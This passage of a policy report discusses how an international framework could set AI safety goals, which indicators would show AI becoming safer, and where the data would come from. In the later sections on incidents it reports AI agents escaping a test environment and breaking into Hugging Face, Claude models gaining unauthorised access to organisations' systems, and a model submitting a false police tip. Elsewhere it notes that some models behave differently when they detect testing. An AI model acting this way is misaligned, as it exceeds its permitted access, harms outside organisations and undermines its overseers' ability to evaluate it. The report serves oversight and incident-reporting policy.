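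The Sendai Framework offers a possible compromise. Alongside its targets on losses and strategies, it has one on support for developing countries and another on access to early warnings. In an AI framework, countries could similarly promise money and training to help poorer countries test models in local languages, report incidents and protect hospitals. This support would still concern safety, while wider access to chips and data is a matter of development policy, which governments could take up when they negotiate a successor to the SDGs.

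Incident reporting could cover both everyday and severe harms. Everyday harms such as fraud are common enough that countries could use them to test a new reporting system before anything worse happens. If governments chose a longer list of goals and targets, they should report on severe risks separately, so that progress on internet access could not offset a failure to test models.

### Are goals too weak for severe risks?

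Many researchers think that AI needs binding limits instead. When governments missed the road target, they gave themselves another ten years to meet it. After a catastrophe caused by losing control of AI, they might not get a second attempt. Testing a high share of models also offers little protection. If independent bodies tested 24 of 25 new models, the share would be 96%, but the untested model could be the dangerous one.

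Competition makes voluntary promises even weaker. A government that slows down its own companies may fall behind a rival, so it has good reason not to slow them down unless it can verify that the rival is doing the same. National reviews like those under the SDGs would not provide that verification, because each country reports on its own progress.

Scholefield and colleagues therefore propose a treaty that would require strict oversight above a compute threshold. Auditors would examine the models and the developer's security and management, and an international network of AI safety institutes could order a pause. Some plans they reviewed go further. One would ban any training run above 2.5 × 10^25 calculations, and others would allow only an international laboratory to build the most powerful models.

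Supporters of goals can reply that such a treaty is not ready. The treaty's advocates disagree about the threshold, and Britain's AI Security Institute has said that current tests cannot certify a model as safe. Targets could lead governments to set up testing bodies, agree on definitions and collect the data that a treaty would need. Goals can also support existing law, as the 2026 road declaration does by encouraging countries to join the UN's treaties on traffic and vehicles.

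Goals sometimes come before law as well. The UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a non-binding resolution in 1948, and the two treaties that turned much of it into law took effect in 1976. A 28-year gap would be far too long for AI. Governments might also use AI safety goals as a reason to put off a treaty.

The objection is right about limits on the most dangerous models, and the reply is right about the institutions needed to enforce them. A framework's targets could include steps towards a treaty. For example, the host countries could promise to agree on a threshold by 2028 and to jointly test ways to verify it. A government that stalled would miss a public deadline.

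The limits themselves should not take the form of gradual targets. If countries promised to halve the number of models that nobody can control, they would be accepting the other half. The road declaration affirms that no road death is acceptable, yet meeting its target would still leave almost 600,000 a year. That may be a reasonable step for road deaths, because governments can only reduce them over time.

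## Which indicators would show that AI is becoming safer?

No single indicator would show that AI is becoming safer. For common harms, the best evidence is the rate of harm per use. For misuse, it is the time experts need to defeat a model's safeguards. Benchmark scores, preparedness scores and years without a catastrophe are much weaker evidence. None of these indicators directly measures the risk of losing control of AI.

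### More incidents or more reports?

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The OECD runs a separate monitor that automatically collects news reports in many languages. Its monthly count peaked at 435 in January 2026.

These increases do not prove that AI is becoming more dangerous. As Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain, an incident count mixes the amount of use, the harm per use and the tendency to report harm:

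recorded incidents = uses × harms per use × share of harms reported

Take an invented AI agent whose failures become rarer from one year to the next. The table gives three versions of the second year:

| | Tasks | Serious failures per million tasks | Actual failures | Share reported | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100 million | 10 | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| Second year, better reporting | 100 million | 8 | 800 | 20% | 160 |
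| Second year, wider use | 300 million | 5 | 1,500 | 10% | 150 |
| Second year, both | 300 million | 5 | 1,500 | 20% | 300 |

In every version of the second year, each task is safer but the number of reported failures rises. When better reporting is the only other change, that number rises by 60% even though the total number of failures falls.

Dividing by the number of tasks does not correct for changes in reporting. In the last row there is one recorded incident per million tasks, the same as in the first year, although the true risk has halved. Inspectors could search a random sample of system logs to estimate how many failures went unreported. A framework could also focus on events that are hard to hide, such as deaths and hospital closures.

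The denominator should be the number of occasions on which the harm could have happened, which differs from one harm to another:

| Harm | What to count | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes by AI agents | Serious failures | Tasks that people give to agents |
| Failures of hospitals or power grids | Hours lost because of AI | Hours in which these services relied on AI |
| Chatbots that encourage self-harm | Harmful conversations | Conversations about self-harm |
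| Fraud with cloned voices | Victims | People whom fraudsters tried to deceive |

The last denominator is the hardest to find, because fraudsters do not report failed attempts. Mengesha and colleagues tried their method on cyberattacks and deepfake scams and concluded that the data were not enough to identify a trend in either. This is a serious gap for a framework with a narrow scope, since severe misuse is one of the three dangers it covers.

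### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues had more success with conversations in which Americans sought support from chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They counted a conversation as harmful if the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million |
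| Share that were harmful | 60% | 33% |
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |

The number of harmful conversations rose by two-thirds and the number of database entries rose sixfold, but the rate of harm fell by almost half. A campaigner and a company could therefore cite accurate figures for opposite conclusions about whether AI is becoming safer.

However, the researchers estimated the rate of harm from OpenAI's published test results rather than by counting harmful conversations. They put the share of difficult test conversations in which OpenAI's models responded badly at about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October, then assumed that other companies' chatbots performed equally well. The estimated rate of harm is therefore an average of one company's test results, weighted by use. It will be wrong if other chatbots improved more slowly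 or if ordinary conversations are easier than the tests. Allowing for some of this uncertainty, Mengesha and colleagues estimated only a 59% probability that use rose while the rate of harm fell.

The incident rate can also fall while individual incidents get worse. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI, finds that use is growing faster than incidents, though it describes its incident data as very noisy. It also finds that the worst incidents are becoming more severe, from chatbots that invented refund policies in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. A rate that counts each of these as one incident won't reflect this change, so a framework should report separate rates for minor and severe harm.

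Surveys provide another check because they measure the share of organisations that have incidents and depend less on what journalists choose to cover. In a business survey that Stanford HAI conducted with McKinsey, 8% of organisations reported an AI incident in both 2024 and 2025, while the AI Incident Database grew by 55%. But among the organisations that had incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%. Managers may not know about every incident or may not want to admit it, so survey results also need checking.

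### What do years without a catastrophe prove?

If AI has never caused a catastrophe, the observed rate is zero. Statisticians can still calculate how high the true risk might be. Suppose the event has the same probability, p, in each of n independent trials. The chance of never seeing it is:

(1 − p)^n

The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. Any higher risk would probably have produced at least one event by now. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives:

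n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

This is the "rule of three". *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces such calculations to papers by Clopper and Pearson in 1934 and Hanley and Lippman-Hand in 1983. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) explains that engineers use similar reasoning to certify equipment that has never failed a test.

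If each year counts as one trial, the bounds are:

| Years without a catastrophe | Upper bound on the yearly risk, rule of three | Exact upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 75% | 53% |
| 10 | 30% | 26% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% | 1% |

The roughly four years since OpenAI released ChatGPT have passed without a catastrophe, but that is compatible with a yearly risk of up to 53%, far higher than almost anyone would accept. Showing that the yearly risk was below 1% would take 300 years without a catastrophe, and AI would have to stay the same throughout.

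Developers can collect many more test results than years of data. If an agent completes 30,000 test tasks without a serious failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is one in 10,000 tasks. But if people then give it a billion tasks, the test result is still compatible with 100,000 serious failures.

### Why AI breaks the rule of three

The rule assumes that the risk stays the same from one trial to the next, but developers replace their models every few months. Suppose they test ten successive models 3,000 times each and find no failures. Pooling the results gives an upper bound of one failure in 10,000 trials, but the newest model's tests support only one in 1,000. Pooling is valid only if new models are no more dangerous than old ones, which is what the indicator is supposed to measure. Similarly, a year without incidents involving the chatbots of 2022 is almost no evidence about the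 safety of the autonomous agents of 2027.

The trials must also be independent. If the 30,000 test tasks were slight rewordings of 300 tasks, they would provide little more evidence than 300 tests, and the upper bound would be closer to one in 100. Failures in real use can also be connected. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so one flaw could cause failures in many places at once.

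The same problem affects models with several layers of protection. Suppose harm occurs only if two safeguards both fail, and each has passed 3,000 tests. The upper bound on each safeguard's failure rate is one in 1,000. Multiplying the two bounds gives one in a million, but this assumes the safeguards fail independently, and a single trick might defeat both. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* describes a method by Bishop and Povyakalo that avoids this assumption. It treats the 6,000 tests as a single set, which gives a much weaker upper bound of one in 2,000.

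Finally, the tests must resemble real use. Criminals look for unusual requests that testers missed, and some models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. Testing also has a mathematical limit. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves that, for any fixed number of tests, harm can be so rare that finding none is not informative evidence of safety.

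Testers can find rare failures faster by deliberately searching for them. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) did this with simulated driving and a simulated humanoid robot, and needed 198 times fewer trials than random testing in one case and 3,100 times fewer in the other. This is a good way to find faults before release, but it does not show how often failures would occur in normal use.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) simulates the conversations a new model would have after release and counts how often it misbehaves. These estimates were informative about the rates after release, and more accurate than estimates from conversations chosen to provoke bad behaviour. The method also works with public collections of conversations, so outside bodies could use it without a company's private records. It could provide a useful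 indicator of common misbehaviour, but the simulation would almost certainly miss a catastrophe that occurs once in a billion conversations.

Another method estimates how likely the next test is to reveal a failure testers have not seen. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026), testing stops once the upper bound on this probability falls below a limit chosen in advance. That would be a better release rule than an arbitrary number of tests. However, the simplest version assumes independent inputs from an unchanging source, so it shares some weaknesses with the rule of three.

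### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Benchmarks are attractive as indicators because they are cheap to run and give every model a score. But *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) showed that many safety benchmarks largely measured how capable a model was.

They first combined the results of 12 ordinary benchmarks, on subjects such as mathematics and medicine, into one score for general ability. They did this with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that best separates the models. For chat models, this score captured about 71% of the variation in the results. They then checked whether models that ranked higher for ability also ranked higher for safety. A correlation of 100% would mean the two rankings were identical, and −100% would mean they were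 reversed.

| Benchmark | Subject | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising what is right in everyday situations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding social stereotypes | 29% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |

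ETHICS and TruthfulQA scores were almost as closely correlated with general ability as maths scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American university entrance exams, are with each other. The correlation between the two exams' maths sections is about 82%. More capable models did worse on sycophancy.

An improvement can be real even when the correlation is high. A model that repeats fewer misconceptions is more truthful, whatever the reason. But the score would probably rise as models improved even if nobody worked on safety, so a government could meet a target based on it without changing anything. Egypt met its child mortality target this way, by continuing its earlier trend. The same increase in ability could also make a model more useful to someone planning an attack.

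The models in that study are now old, but newer work has found similar problems. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. If two benchmarks measure the same thing, they should rank the models in a similar order. But benchmarks on the same safety subject, such as bias or refusing harmful requests, often produced rankings with little in common. Test format, such as multiple choice, was about twice as good as subject at predicting which benchmarks would agree. The main findings held for models from before and after October 2024.

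In BBQ, a popular test of bias, a model might read that Maria and John went to the gym together and then be asked who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that answers "John" may be relying on a stereotype, or it may be reasoning badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ was more closely related to scores on reasoning benchmarks than on other bias benchmarks. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish when they release a model.

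Desai and colleagues acknowledge that low agreement does not prove that the tests are bad. "Bias" covers many different faults, and a model can have one without the others. But then a target to "reduce bias" would be too vague, and governments could choose whichever test gave the best result. Even the same questions can give different results when the answer format changes. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that models scored about 20 points lower for resisting sycophancy in multiple-choice tests than when they answered freely.

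Many benchmark designers provide little evidence that their tests work. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 53% came with evidence that they measured what their designers intended. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without these, readers can't tell whether a two-point improvement is real or due to chance.

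Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, looked at 210 safety benchmarks. They found that 81% covered only risks that researchers already understood and 79% relied mainly on pass or fail rates. Only 36 of the benchmarks distinguished between levels of severity. Yu and colleagues suggest at least adjusting the results for how often people make each kind of request:

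expected rate of harmful answers = (1 − refusal rate) × share of requests of that kind

An older model, Claude 3 Haiku, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate. Hateful requests were also almost three times as common in a collection of real conversations. Combining the refusal rates with these frequencies gives about 11 harmful answers on self-harm and 69 on hate per million requests. This measure is more informative than refusal rates alone, but it still counts an insult and instructions for a biological weapon equally.

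Good scores may also not carry over to real use. Bengio and colleagues cite a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models that had done well on benchmarks still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers.

### How long does a benchmark stay useful?

A benchmark is saturated when it can no longer distinguish between the best models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 benchmarks, mostly of general ability, and found that 29 were highly saturated. These included 43% of the benchmarks less than two years old and 55% of those more than five years old, but the difference between the age groups was not statistically significant.

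They measured saturation by comparing the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the uncertainty in their scores:

saturation = exp(−R²)

R = (best score − fifth-best score) ÷ standard error of the difference

A saturation score of 0.7 or more counts as high. To stop a few very large benchmarks from dominating the results, Akhtar and colleagues replaced the number of questions with its square root, so they treated a benchmark with 10,000 questions as if it had 100. If the best model on that benchmark scores 95% and the fifth scores 93%, the standard error is 3.4 points, R is 0.6 and saturation is 0.70. With all 10,000 questions counted, R would be about 6 and saturation almost zero.

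The claim that about half of the benchmarks are saturated depends heavily on the number of questions used. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, though the order of the benchmarks changed little. Their finding that larger benchmarks take longer to saturate is more useful for designers. Keeping the questions secret made no clear difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had secret questions.

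A safety benchmark could be saturated because the best models have solved the problem or because they all fail equally often. Either way, it would be a poor basis for a target that lasts until 2030. A framework could instead name the ability or behaviour to test and let a technical body replace the questions. Testers would need to run the old and new versions on the same models for a while, since otherwise lower scores on a harder test could look like a decline in safety.

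### How hard is it to defeat a model's safeguards?

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* warned in July 2026 that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI capabilities. To test this claim over time, governments would need to measure the strength of safeguards separately from the capabilities of models.

The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its experts take to get a model to answer a wide range of harmful requests that it should refuse. In the biological misuse tests described in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, this took 10 minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. The institute still defeated the safeguards of every system it tested.

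Expert time is easier to understand than a benchmark score, because people know what an hour is without knowing how the test works. It has no maximum, so it will not saturate in the same way. It also seems to measure more than general ability. In a separate comparison based on a public competition, differences in ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. The institute thinks strong safeguards depend mostly on how much effort companies put into them.

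The times of 10 minutes and seven hours come from only two models, so they do not show that safeguards are improving everywhere. Simple attacks still worked on some recent systems, and safeguards against other kinds of misuse were often weaker than those for biology. The time also depends on who is attacking, since a more experienced team could make a model look less safe. A method that took seven hours to discover might take minutes to repeat once it became public. An international indicator would need teams of similar skill, a fixed list of subjects and regular retests of older models.

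An average could be misleading too. Suppose four models each take ten hours to defeat and a fifth takes six minutes. The average is about eight hours, but a criminal would use the fifth model. The headline figure should therefore be the shortest time for any widely available model with dangerous abilities, including open models, whose safeguards users can often remove cheaply.

Even this figure would not measure the number of attacks or the damage they cause. The institute notes that an answer can break a company's rules without being accurate or useful to a beginner. The indicator also covers only misuse, and safeguards against misuse may do nothing to stop a model from acting against its users' wishes.

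### Preparedness scores and COVID-19

Most existing AI indexes score countries on their laws and institutions, on the assumption that better-prepared countries will suffer less harm. COVID-19 tested the same assumption in public health. The Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019, scored countries on how well they could prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, and on their health systems, compliance with international norms and exposure to biological threats. The United States ranked first but went on to have one of the highest COVID-19 death rates among rich countries.

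One country could be an exception, so researchers compared scores and outcomes across many. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, found that countries' index scores did not correlate with their detection response times or death rates. According to *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, most studies found that countries with higher scores did not have better outcomes, and several found that they had more deaths.

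Preparation is unlikely to have caused deaths. Countries with high scores tend to be rich, and rich countries have older populations, which may have been more vulnerable to the virus, and more international travel, which may have brought it earlier. This is called confounding, because other differences between the countries affect the result and hide the effect of preparation.

Better-prepared countries recorded COVID-19 deaths more completely, according to *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*. Suppose 1,000 people per million die in each of two countries. If the prepared country records 90% of the deaths and the other records 30%, their official death rates will be 900 and 300 per million, and preparation will seem to have tripled the death rate. Better reporting can make AI look more dangerous in the same way.

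Comparing similar places reduces both problems but does not give a clear answer. *The Global Health Security Index* (Goldschmidt, 2022) compared only major EU countries and Britain. The correlation coefficient r, which runs from −1 to 1, is negative when higher scores go with fewer deaths. Early in the pandemic, r was 0.52. By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 r was −0.55. Preparation may have helped more as the pandemic went on, but the reversal also lets an analyst support either conclusion by choosing the date.

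*State-level public health preparedness indices as predictors of COVID-19 mortality outcomes* (Boyce, 2023) tested two other indexes on American states during 2020. At first, states rated as better prepared reported more deaths. In the next period, higher scores on one index were associated with lower excess mortality (fewer deaths above the normal level). Boyce found no other significant links.

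These studies show that a high preparedness score is not good evidence of a low death rate, even for a danger that experts had studied for decades. They do not prove that preparation is useless, since a laboratory can be essential in an outbreak even if a total score that includes it does not predict death rates. AI preparedness scores deserve even less trust for now, because there has been no comparable disaster to test them against.

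Governments could test parts of their preparation for AI incidents before one happens. In a surprise exercise, for example, a hospital could switch off an AI system and measure how long staff took to restore normal care without it. Index makers could also state in advance which outcomes their scores should predict and by what date, so that they could not choose a favourable comparison later.

### Which indicators deserve a place?

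Each type of indicator can support a different claim, and only some of them are suitable for targets:

| Indicator | Place in a framework | What a good result would justify saying |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of a common harm | Target, with the total number of harms beside it | This use of AI causes less harm per use than before |
| Number of recorded incidents | Published without a target | At least this many incidents happened |
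| Years without a catastrophe | None | The yearly risk was probably not extremely high |
| Failure rate in realistic tests | Supporting evidence for each new model | This model rarely fails in situations like these |
| Safety benchmark score | Supporting evidence, with general ability beside it | Newer models do better on this test |
| Expert time to defeat safeguards | Target, once different teams get similar results | This kind of misuse has become harder |
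| Preparedness score | Separate targets for important laws and bodies, with no total | The country has this law or testing body |

For loss of control, the framework would have to rely mainly on process indicators, such as the share of frontier models that independent bodies test before release. Governments could say that testing had become more common, but not that the risk had fallen.

Failed safety tests deserve more weight than passed ones. Experts who defeat a safeguard prove that it can fail, but a safeguard that withstands their attempts might still fail against a better team. A framework could therefore require governments to explain publicly what they will do about each serious failure, and forbid them to present a passed test as proof that a model is safe.

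## Where would the data come from?

Governments could use public documents to find out which AI laws and testing bodies exist. Data on how frontier models behave would have to come mainly from the companies that build them, and outsiders can rarely check it. Experience with the SDGs suggests that countries can agree within a few years on how to measure something and still not produce the figures.

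### How the UN graded its data

The UN's statisticians had nine months to draft the SDG indicators, and nobody had ever measured many of the things the targets described. In 2016 the IAEG-SDGs began sorting the indicators into data tiers:

| Tier | Meaning | At adoption | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Agreed method, and at least half of the relevant countries in every region produce data regularly | 83 | 165 |
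| II | Agreed method, but countries do not produce data regularly | 59 | 61 |
| III | No agreed method yet | 83 | 0 |
| Mixed | Different parts of the indicator are in different tiers | 5 | 8 |

Tier I also requires data for at least half the population in each region. Even so, a Tier I indicator can lack figures for almost half the world's countries.

More than a third of the SDG indicators started in Tier III, meaning they had no agreed method, and by 2020 none remained there. UN agencies, governments and outside experts wrote definitions and tested survey questions, work that had often taken much longer before the SDGs. This is encouraging for AI, where most indicators would also start without an agreed method.

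Data did not always become available after indicators were set. For the goals on gender equality, cities, climate action, and peace and justice, less than 30% of the data needed to measure trends exist, even though a trend requires only two data points since 2015. Many of the more complicated indicators still have gaps or rely on substitutes.

The IAEG-SDGs attributes the data gaps to missing surveys and records, legal obstacles, low priority and the sensitivity of some subjects. All of these would also affect data on AI. For example, a government may have no legal right to a company's test results, or may treat a failure in its power grid as secret for security reasons.

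### The money that did not arrive

A 2015 estimate put the cost of monitoring the SDGs at $1 billion a year. A 2016 estimate for 144 low- and middle-income countries was $2.8 billion to $3 billion a year, or about $20 million per country, even without the Tier III indicators.

Governments and UN agencies expected new funding once the goals were in place, but most of it never came. National statistical offices took on more work with flat or shrinking budgets. According to the IAEG-SDGs, the cost estimates did not necessarily influence which indicators the UN chose.

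An AI framework could have far fewer indicators, and data for some would be cheap to collect. The World Internet Conference used public sources to answer 130 questions about each of 24 countries. Covering all 193 UN members would take about 25,000 answers. If each took an hour to find and check, 14 people could do the work in a year. Testing frontier models costs much more because it requires scarce experts, computing power and the developer's cooperation. Governments should therefore agree who will pay for each indicator before they adopt it.

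### Who holds the data on AI?

There are four main sources of data:

| Source | Who holds the data | Who may see it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company disclosures | The developer | Anyone, but only what the developer publishes | Unreleased models, and countries whose developers publish little |
| State testing bodies | The testing body and the developer | Mostly those two, with public summaries | Countries without a testing body, and models that developers do not submit |
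| Incident databases | The organisations that run them | Anyone | Incidents that never reach the news, especially outside English-speaking countries |
| Legal reports | A regulator | Mostly the regulator | Countries without a reporting law, and incidents too minor to qualify |

Military AI is largely missing from all four. The EU's AI Act exempts it, and the World Internet Conference left it out of its assessment.

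Developers have the most useful data, including records of what their models did and how many tasks people gave them. Their public reporting is uneven. Stanford HAI found that almost all leading developers report scores on tests of general ability, but few report results on tests of safety or fairness.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies out of 100 for how much they disclose. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may be due to the new companies and questions added to the index in 2025. But the companies disclosed little about the effects of their models after release, and without that information nobody can calculate a rate of harm per use.

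### State testing bodies

Public testing bodies can see information that developers do not publish. They can also discover incidents themselves, as the UK AI Security Institute did when a Claude model took unsanctioned actions during the institute's cybersecurity tests.

Testing institutes often need the developer's consent to access a model. In September 2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the British institute. Three months later, a minister told MPs that the institute "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment", according to the UK Parliament's *USA* (2026). Both statements can be true, because the institute can test most leading models and still miss one. Calculating the share of models tested would require a full list of releases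 and a record of which body tested each one.

Joint tests could make results from different countries easier to compare. In 2024, the British and American institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. A wider network of state institutes then tried out shared methods on Meta's Llama 3.1, which anyone could download, so the institutes did not have to negotiate access. Each additional institute that joins a test of a closed model needs the developer's permission.

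China was not among the network's ten founding members, so an indicator based on the network's tests could leave out the three Chinese companies among the nine that the Future of Life Institute grades. China could supply its own results, but other governments would want to know how its testers got them.

### Incident databases

Incident databases can be compiled without companies' permission. Human editors at the AI Incident Database review each submitted case, which produces better records but takes time. Its records are skewed towards English-language media and prominent cases. The OECD's automated monitor finds far more incidents, averaging 326 a month over six months.

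Neither database can include an incident that no journalist or member of the public has noticed. If an AI agent breaks into a company's server, the company may not notice the attack, or may not know that an AI system was responsible. These databases are good for finding types of harm that regulators have not thought of, but poor for comparing countries.

### Laws that require reports

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national regulators. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to fine these developers in August 2026. The reporting duty applies to any developer that offers such a model in the EU, including American and Chinese developers, but it does not cover models they keep off the European market.

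Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The public cannot see the individual reports, but the office must publish anonymised annual summaries from 2027. New York has passed a similar law, due to take effect in January 2027, with a 72-hour deadline.

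The American state laws may not last. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, so a global indicator that relied on California's reports could lose its main American source.

Britain has relied on voluntary commitments. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. The chair of the House of Commons science committee then wrote to the AI minister to ask what reporting requirements covered such incidents, whether they were adequate, and whether voluntary commitments were still enough (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). China requires network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents quickly, but it wrote those rules for networks rather than for AI.

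Most other countries have even less to offer, as the gaps in the World Internet Conference's assessment suggest.

The existing laws also define incidents differently and use different deadlines. If one country counts every serious cybersecurity breach and another counts only deaths, their combined total is meaningless. A framework would need one definition of a severe incident that every country used for international reporting, even if its own law covered more.

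### When a company controls the evidence

A recent case shows how hard it can be to check a company's data even when the company cooperates. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent part of 2026 examining how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic gave METR internal data and documents.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate seen between March 2024 and October 2025. It also estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI's help with research accounted for most of the faster pace. This matters for loss of control because, if AI systems speed up the development of their successors, people may have less time to notice and correct a dangerous fault.

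METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report and removed most of what METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and describe in general terms what was missing.

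Liam Byrne, chair of the British Parliament's business committee, asked for the full report, but Anthropic refused. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" but called this a trade-off. In a letter with the same title, also dated 4 December, Byrne (2026) asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that even a good reason not to publish something does not justify withholding it from a committee that scrutinises the industry.

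Byrne's distinction is sensible for a global framework. Anthropic keeps its research methods secret partly for safety, since publishing them could help competitors build dangerous models sooner. But that does not explain why it should withhold them from a public body with secure facilities.

METR's access to private data was still valuable. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) compared the company's public statements with that data. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An indicator based only on the company's report would not have reflected that doubt.

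Statistical offices already handle confidential business data by collecting figures from each company and publishing only the total. This works less well when there are very few companies. The Future of Life Institute grades one developer based in France and one based in Britain, so a national total for either country would be that company's figure. Even with two companies, each could subtract its own figure from the total to find the other's. A framework could publish a worldwide total instead, but then the public could not tell which government needed to act.

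### When nobody notices an incident

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The company had asked it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026).

Philadelphia police did not know about the false homicide tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after the event, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*. They then found the tip in the website's records, where it had been marked as spam and never passed on to investigators.

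The harm was small, but almost every source of data had failed. The police had a record of the tip but did not know that an AI system had written it, and only the company could connect the tip to its model. There was no news story, so the incident databases had nothing to collect. The European and Californian laws would probably not have required a report, since they focus on much more serious harm.

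Two days after telling the police, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The report described several kinds of unintended action, including cases on government websites, and Anthropic judged that they had done little harm. The company notified the agencies involved but did not name them publicly, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Withholding the names is reasonable, but it usually prevents outsiders from asking the affected organisation for its own account.

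Anthropic's more serious incidents show that even a company that searches its own records can miss things. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reported that Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations.

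The search had missed some transcripts, which staff found in August while collecting records for METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then ran an automated scan of 481 million transcripts, which flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review. The scan found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

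This search was much larger than any outside body could easily do, and it makes it less likely that Anthropic missed many similar incidents. But the first stage looked only for signs of internet access, and the second relied on the company's own model. Other developers may not have searched at all, in which case a count of reported incidents would make them look safer than Anthropic.

California's 15-day reporting deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, so a company that finds one after seven months can still report it on time. For every serious incident, a framework should therefore record both the time from the event to its discovery, which shows how well the developer monitors its models, and the time from discovery to the report. Developers should also have to keep records long enough for inspectors to search them.

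### Data tiers for AI indicators

Strictly, AI safety indicators would start in Tier III, because governments have not agreed on a method for measuring any of them. The tiers below are illustrative and assume that governments adopted the best method now available:

| Indicator | Tier | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a country requires developers to report serious AI incidents | I | Researchers can look up the law |
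| Share of frontier models that an independent body tested before release | II | Governments could agree on a definition, but developers do not always submit or disclose tests |
| Number of severe incidents that developers reported to regulators | II | Some laws define such incidents, but few countries collect reports |
| Expert time to defeat a model's safeguards | III | Different teams have no common test |
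| Serious failures per million agent tasks | III | Developers have not agreed on what counts as a task or a failure |
| Hours of hospital or power-grid failure that AI caused | III | Operators record failures but have no standard way to tell whether AI was the cause |

The indicators closest to harm are in Tier III, the lowest tier. A framework that accepted only Tier I indicators would be easy to start, as the MDGs were, but it would measure little except laws. The SDGs accepted many Tier III indicators, and most of the missing methods were developed within four years. A compromise would be to adopt a few Tier III indicators, giving each one a named agency, a budget and a deadline for developing its method, and to set no numerical target until the data existed.

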